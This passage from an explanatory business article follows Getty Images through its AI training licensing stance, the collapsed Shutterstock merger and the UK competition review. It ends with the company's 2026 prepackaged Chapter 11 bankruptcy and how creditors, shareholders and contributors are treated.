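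That may be why he has also appealed to governments. In January 2024 he urged Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to support the creative industries, which he said made up about 10% of the economy. He said in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Getty Images CEO urges PM to support UK creative sector* (2024) that trading them off against AI was risky. The British government has since moved away from a policy that favoured AI developers. Gould credits much of that change to lobbying by musicians, artists and publishers, and does not mention Peters.

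### Replies from developers and artists

Developers mainly reply that training is lawful because a model learns general patterns from pictures and uses them to make new ones. Smith's judgment gives them some support. She described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, and the pictures that Stable Diffusion makes as novel. But she said this while deciding whether the model was a copy, and did not decide whether the copying needed to train it was lawful. American courts also apply different law.

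Artists have their own objections. In surveys by DACS, a British society that collects royalties for artists, 96% of visual artists said they had not given permission for their work to be used to train AI, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether it had been. Their median income in 2024 was £12,500. These figures cover artists in general, so they don't show what Getty's contributors think of its licences. But Gould's wider complaint does apply to Getty. She says the deals mostly benefit large companies and the money needs to reach individuals. She suggests that societies such as DACS could negotiate licences for all their members at once.

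Getty paid its contributors an average of about $377 each in 2024 for licences of every kind, though some earn far more and many earn almost nothing. Its AI business is much smaller, so a share of it is unlikely to change most contributors' incomes.

### Selling training access while suing over training

Getty's lawsuits are consistent with its sale of training licences. Peters objects that Stability AI took photographs without permission or payment, whereas a company that buys a licence has permission and has paid. The sales may help Getty in California, where it argues that unlicensed training damages the market for training licences. That argument is stronger if Getty can point to actual buyers. Stability AI could reply that a lost fee counts as harm only if the law entitled Getty to charge it, which is the question in dispute.

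The OpenAI agreement is harder to reconcile with Peters's earlier criticism. In 2023 he had named DALL-E among the services whose origins troubled him, and three years later he signed a deal with its maker. The deal covers only display, so it does not permit the kind of training he had criticised. Nothing public suggests that it settled his complaint about how OpenAI had built DALL-E. Getty may have preferred a paying partner to another lawsuit it could not afford.

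His principle is weakest when applied to Getty's own contributors. Getty can license many of their pictures because they signed general agreements, some of them probably before image generators existed. That may be enough in law, but it is weaker consent than a photographer's decision to allow AI training. In 2024 Peters told The Hollywood Reporter that some people wanted creators to be "automated away", a remark that Editor & Publisher quoted. A generator that shares its revenue treats photographers better than one that pays them nothing, but it can still reduce demand for their work, because a customer who generates a picture with Getty's tool may no longer need to license a photograph.

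## The Shutterstock merger and the 2026 bankruptcy

### The terms of January 2025

While Getty was suing Stability AI, Peters was also trying to make the company larger and reduce its debt burden. On 7 January 2025 he and Paul Hennessy, the chief executive of Shutterstock, announced that their companies would merge. Getty Images and Shutterstock (2025) put the combined company's enterprise value, roughly the value of its shares plus its net debt, at $3.7 billion. Getty was the buyer, though the companies called the deal a "merger of equals". The new company would keep Getty's name, Peters would run it, Mark Getty would chair it, and Shutterstock would choose four of its eleven directors.

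Shutterstock's shareholders could ask for $28.85 in cash for each share, for 13.67 Getty shares, or for a mixture of $9.50 in cash and 9.17 Getty shares. The three offers had equal value if a Getty share was worth $2.11:

13.67237 × $2.11 = $28.85

9.17 × $2.11 + $9.50 = $28.85

Getty would pay a total of about $331 million in cash and 319.4 million new shares, regardless of which form of payment individual Shutterstock shareholders chose. Getty's existing shareholders would own 54.7% of the combined company and Shutterstock's would own 45.3%. About two-thirds of the price was in Getty shares, so the value of the offer would fall if Getty's share price fell.

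### Peters' case and the objections

Peters said the merger would "strengthen our financial foundation" and pay for more event coverage, new technology and a broader library. The two companies had combined revenue of nearly $2 billion in 2024. They expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year by the third year, mostly by cutting duplicate overhead. They planned to use the extra cash to repay debt faster. They also promised photographers more opportunities to reach customers.

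The savings were the most concrete part of this case and would have gone first to the owners and lenders. Holders of about 82% of Shutterstock's shares voted for the merger in June 2025 (Shutterstock, 2025).

Many customers, especially British news organisations, disliked the merger because they feared having fewer places to buy pictures and paying more for them. They took their concerns to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that reviews mergers, which also heard from trade associations, competitors and picture suppliers. Photographers had reason to worry too, because those unhappy with Getty's royalties would no longer have been able to offer their work to Shutterstock instead. The CMA, however, judged the deal by its effect on customers.

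### Clearance in Washington, a condition in London

The US Department of Justice finished its review on 23 February 2026 and imposed no conditions, according to an announcement that day by Getty Images and Shutterstock (2026). Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, dates the clearance to April, which is probably a mistake. By May, only the UK had yet to decide.

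The CMA had begun its first-stage review in August 2025 and found in October that the merger could harm competition. Getty and Shutterstock offered to sell Shutterstock's whole editorial business and, for stock pictures, to cap UK prices and keep certain products on sale. The CMA rejected the package on 3 November and moved to a full investigation. One reason, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, was that the companies submitted their final proposals on the last day of a five-day window, which left the CMA little time to study complicated promises about future conduct.

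In February 2026 the CMA provisionally dropped its concern about stock pictures but kept the one about editorial pictures. The companies then reduced their offer, proposing to sell only Backgrid and Splash, two Shutterstock agencies known for celebrity and paparazzi pictures, and keep the main editorial business. They may have thought they had more room to bargain with only the editorial concern left.

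Getty Images (2026) rejected the remaining finding, saying the analysis did not reflect the make-up of the British market. In their *Parties’ Response to CMA Interim Report* (2026), Getty Images and Shutterstock said they did not recognise the CMA's market share figures and argued that the customers who had given evidence were unrepresentative.

### Why the CMA treated news and stock pictures differently

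The CMA set out its reasoning on 15 May 2026 in a summary of its final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc*. Getty was the clear leader in editorial pictures in the UK, and the merged company would have held a share close to or above 50%. British editors wanted one supplier to cover news, sport, entertainment and archive pictures, but few suppliers could. Apart from Shutterstock, Getty's main competitors were Reuters, the Associated Press and PA Media, which works with the picture agency Alamy. Customers thought all three were stronger in news than in other subjects.

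Shutterstock was much smaller than Getty, but it earned more from editorial pictures in the UK than at least two of those three. Customers considered it a particularly good substitute for Getty for entertainment and archive pictures. They filled gaps with freelancers and social media, but worried about the authenticity, quality and licensing of social media pictures. The CMA saw no sign that a new competitor would arrive within a few years.

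Customers have an interest in opposing a merger that might raise their prices, so Getty had some reason to question their evidence. But customers also know which agency they would call if Getty became too expensive, and none of those the CMA consulted supported the companies' offer to sell Backgrid and Splash.

In stock pictures, Shutterstock competed closely with Getty, especially with iStock, but both faced strong competition from Adobe and some from the design site Canva. Generative AI was adding to that competition. Many customers already used pictures that AI had made or altered, and a quarter of those in the CMA's survey expected to use it considerably more over the next two years. The CMA concluded that the large AI companies, though they sold no photographs, would increasingly limit what Getty and Shutterstock could charge. It also found that customers had adopted Adobe's image generator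 far more widely than Getty's or Shutterstock's. Competition from generative AI, which Peters was fighting in court, helped the merger through the stock half of the review.

The CMA cleared the merger on condition that Shutterstock sold its entire editorial business to one or more buyers that the CMA approved. Selling only Backgrid and Splash would not have been enough, because most of the competition with Getty came from the brand Shutterstock Editorial, formerly Rex Features. The condition looked fairly mild, because the companies had described the business as "peripheral to Shutterstock's core operations" and expected most of their savings to come from stock pictures, which they could still combine.

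### Getty walks away

On 30 June 2026 Getty's board voted unanimously not to go ahead with the sale, and to end the merger once the agreement's deadline passed on 6 July. It gave Shutterstock formal notice on 7 July. Peters, who had promoted the merger for eighteen months, sat on the board and so presumably voted to end it.

In its SEC filing, Getty Images said the merger agreement did not oblige it to accept the CMA's condition, but this does not explain why it wanted to leave the deal. Margot Daly, who chaired the CMA's inquiry, called the decision "ultimately a commercial choice" in the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026). She pointed out that the companies had once offered to sell the same business and that talks with several possible buyers were at an advanced stage.

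The price may have mattered more than the condition. Reuters reported that Getty's shares were trading at about $0.87 after the board's announcement, which made the mixed offer worth about $17.48 for each Shutterstock share:

9.17 × $0.87 + $9.50 = $17.48

Shutterstock's shares fell about 29% on the news, from around $14 to $9.95. Getty would have paid well above the market price, and the cash alone was close to what investors thought a share was worth without the merger.

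On the other hand, savings of $150 million or more a year were large for a company whose shares were worth about $366 million in total. If Peters and the board still believed their estimate, they gave up the most obvious way to make Getty's debts affordable. They had also spent about $60.4 million on the merger by the end of June.

### From record revenue to bankruptcy

Getty's revenue reached a record $981.3 million in 2025, but the company lost $206.2 million. In April 2026 it borrowed to pay the first large judgment over the warrants it had refused to honour in 2022. On its first-quarter earnings call, the company told investors that this payment was "fully manageable within our liquidity position" (Getty Images, *GETY Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The assurance covered only that payment. A second group of warrant holders was also suing, and won in June.

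Getty Images reported $81.6 million of cash and unused credit at the end of June, against $2.1 billion of debt. In July it drew the last $30 million of its credit line. Its debt included $628.4 million of 10.5% notes for the merger, which it had to redeem once the merger ended. Getty must have kept most of the money from the notes in reserve, since it could not have repaid them from $81.6 million.

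On 10 August Getty warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business for another year, and said it had hired Guggenheim Securities to look for financing. It then missed the due date for some interest payments but paid them on 30 September, within the 30-day grace period. Equibles' *GETY · Getty Images Holdings, Inc. · Documents*, an index of the company's SEC filings, gives this sequence.

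The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Getty's shares at the end of September because the price was abnormally low, and began to delist them. The shares moved to an over-the-counter market and closed at $0.09 on 30 September. Getty postponed the annual shareholders' meeting planned for 8 October.

On 12 October the company announced a deal with its main lenders and its largest owners, the Getty family and Koch. The company and six American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 21 October. The filing was a prepackaged Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy in which the main creditors agree to a plan before the company files. The company keeps operating while a court considers the plan, and the advance agreement usually shortens the case. Peters called the filing "a procedural step".

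### Why Getty failed financially

Getty told the court that its troubles had three causes outside its day-to-day business, according to Schrader. Warrant holders had won more than $200 million in judgments and interest, the merger had collapsed, and Getty owed about $239 million a year in debt payments under arrangements it said were meant to support it only until the merger closed. Sales at iStock and to advertising agencies had also weakened, but the company called those trends "manageable" and said they would not have led to bankruptcy on their own.

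The results for the second quarter of 2026 mostly support this account. Revenue fell 2.5% to $229.1 million, a drop of about $6 million from a year earlier. Interest rose over the same period from $36.6 million to $57.3 million, an increase of $20.7 million. The extra interest therefore cost Getty more than three times as much as the lost sales. The merger notes probably explain most of it:

10.5% × $628.4 million ÷ 4 = $16.5 million a quarter

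That also raises a question about the third cause, because the $239 million a year may have included interest on the merger notes. If it did, Getty's annual payments would have fallen by about $66 million, to about $173 million, when it redeemed the notes. That would still have been a heavy burden for a company with so little cash.

The company was right that these problems had little to do with how many photographs it sold, which is what it meant by "outside", but management and the board were responsible for much of what happened. The warrant judgments followed from Getty's refusal to let investors use their warrants, and its board ended the merger when a conditional approval was available. The debts also came from decisions, some of them made under earlier owners.

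Others think AI played a larger part. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, blames debt and legal bills first but adds that AI was eroding Getty's margins. In May, Peters had told investors that advertising agencies and microstock, the cheap stock pictures that iStock sells, remained "challenged". AI-generated pictures are often good enough for these agencies and for microstock buyers. The CMA's survey suggests that the pressure from AI will grow.

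Getty had just had its best year for revenue, which makes it harder to argue that stock photography was failing anyway and bankruptcy was inevitable. According to Getty Images (2026), sales to corporate customers, which made up over 60% of the total, grew by nearly 6% in the first quarter of 2026. Editorial pictures also face less competition from AI image generators, because a newspaper reporting on a match needs a photograph of that match.

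The weak areas probably contributed indirectly to the bankruptcy. A company with fast-growing sales can often persuade lenders to wait, but Getty's sales were flat or falling. If its debts had been smaller, it could have survived a 2.5% fall in revenue for years, and perhaps adapted. Given the debts and judgments it had in 2026, strong sales at iStock would have given it more time but would not have paid a $200 million legal bill.

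Getty had an incentive to call its business healthy, because customers and photographers might otherwise have left. The commitment from the Getty family and Koch is better evidence, because they knew the company well and were risking their own money. But they were buying into a company with far less debt, so their investment is stronger evidence of what Getty is worth after the bankruptcy than of whether stock photographs will sell in ten years.

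### Who gets what

The plan would remove more than $500 million of debt and return Getty to private ownership. It treats the groups with a stake in the company very differently:

| Group | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Secured lenders outside the investor group | New debt of the same face value, at lower interest and with later repayment dates |
| Holders of $270 million of unsecured notes | About $170.2 million in cash |
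| Investors with remaining warrant claims | Nothing |
| Shareholders | Nothing, and their shares disappear |
| Getty family and Koch | Ownership of the company in return for new investment |
| Managers | A share plan of up to 10% of the company |
| Contributors | The same agreements, royalty rates and payments |

The unsecured notes had no assets of the company pledged behind them, so their holders were taking more risk than the secured lenders. They would recover 63% of what Getty owed them:

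$170.2 million ÷ $270 million = 0.63

Getty Images' announcement of the deal, *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026), put the new investment at "up to $533 million". About $100 million of that is debt the investors already held and would exchange for shares, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026). That leaves at most about $433 million in cash. Up to $143 million of the cash is a loan from a Koch affiliate to keep Getty running during the bankruptcy, and the loan would also convert into shares when the bankruptcy ends. Getty had borrowed $85 million of it by 26 October.

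The investors who won $67.8 million in New York state court in July do worst compared with what they had expected. They would get nothing because the plan treats their claims like shares. US bankruptcy law generally treats claims for damages over a company's shares this way, so that investors cannot move ahead of other shareholders by suing. Alta and CRCM, which had made much the same complaint, collected their money six months before the filing.

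They might still object that the Getty family and Koch, who together held most of the old shares, would end up owning the company. But the family and Koch would lose their old shares like everyone else, and they are paying for the new ones. Small shareholders have no such chance to buy back in.

Contributors fare better under the plan than one might expect in a bankruptcy, though it does not raise their royalties. Getty told them by email that submissions, licensing and royalties would continue as before, and that they could expect October's payment by the 30th. It had good reason to keep that promise, because over 600,000 people supply its pictures and could take new work elsewhere.

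The plan would also cancel any share options Peters held, including any he received in the exchange Getty offered staff in March. The new share plan could replace them, but it is unclear whether he would receive anything from it.

Creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan. In a Chapter 11 case, a group of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those voting are in favour and they hold at least two-thirds of the debt held by all who vote. Holders of 83.5% of the unsecured notes and about 89% of the secured bonds and term loans had already agreed to support it, as had all the lenders behind Getty's credit line, so approval was likely. The court also had to confirm the plan, and Getty expected to complete it by the end of the year. By early December, neither the result of the vote nor a court decision appeared to be public, and there was no announcement about whether Peters would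 stay as chief executive.
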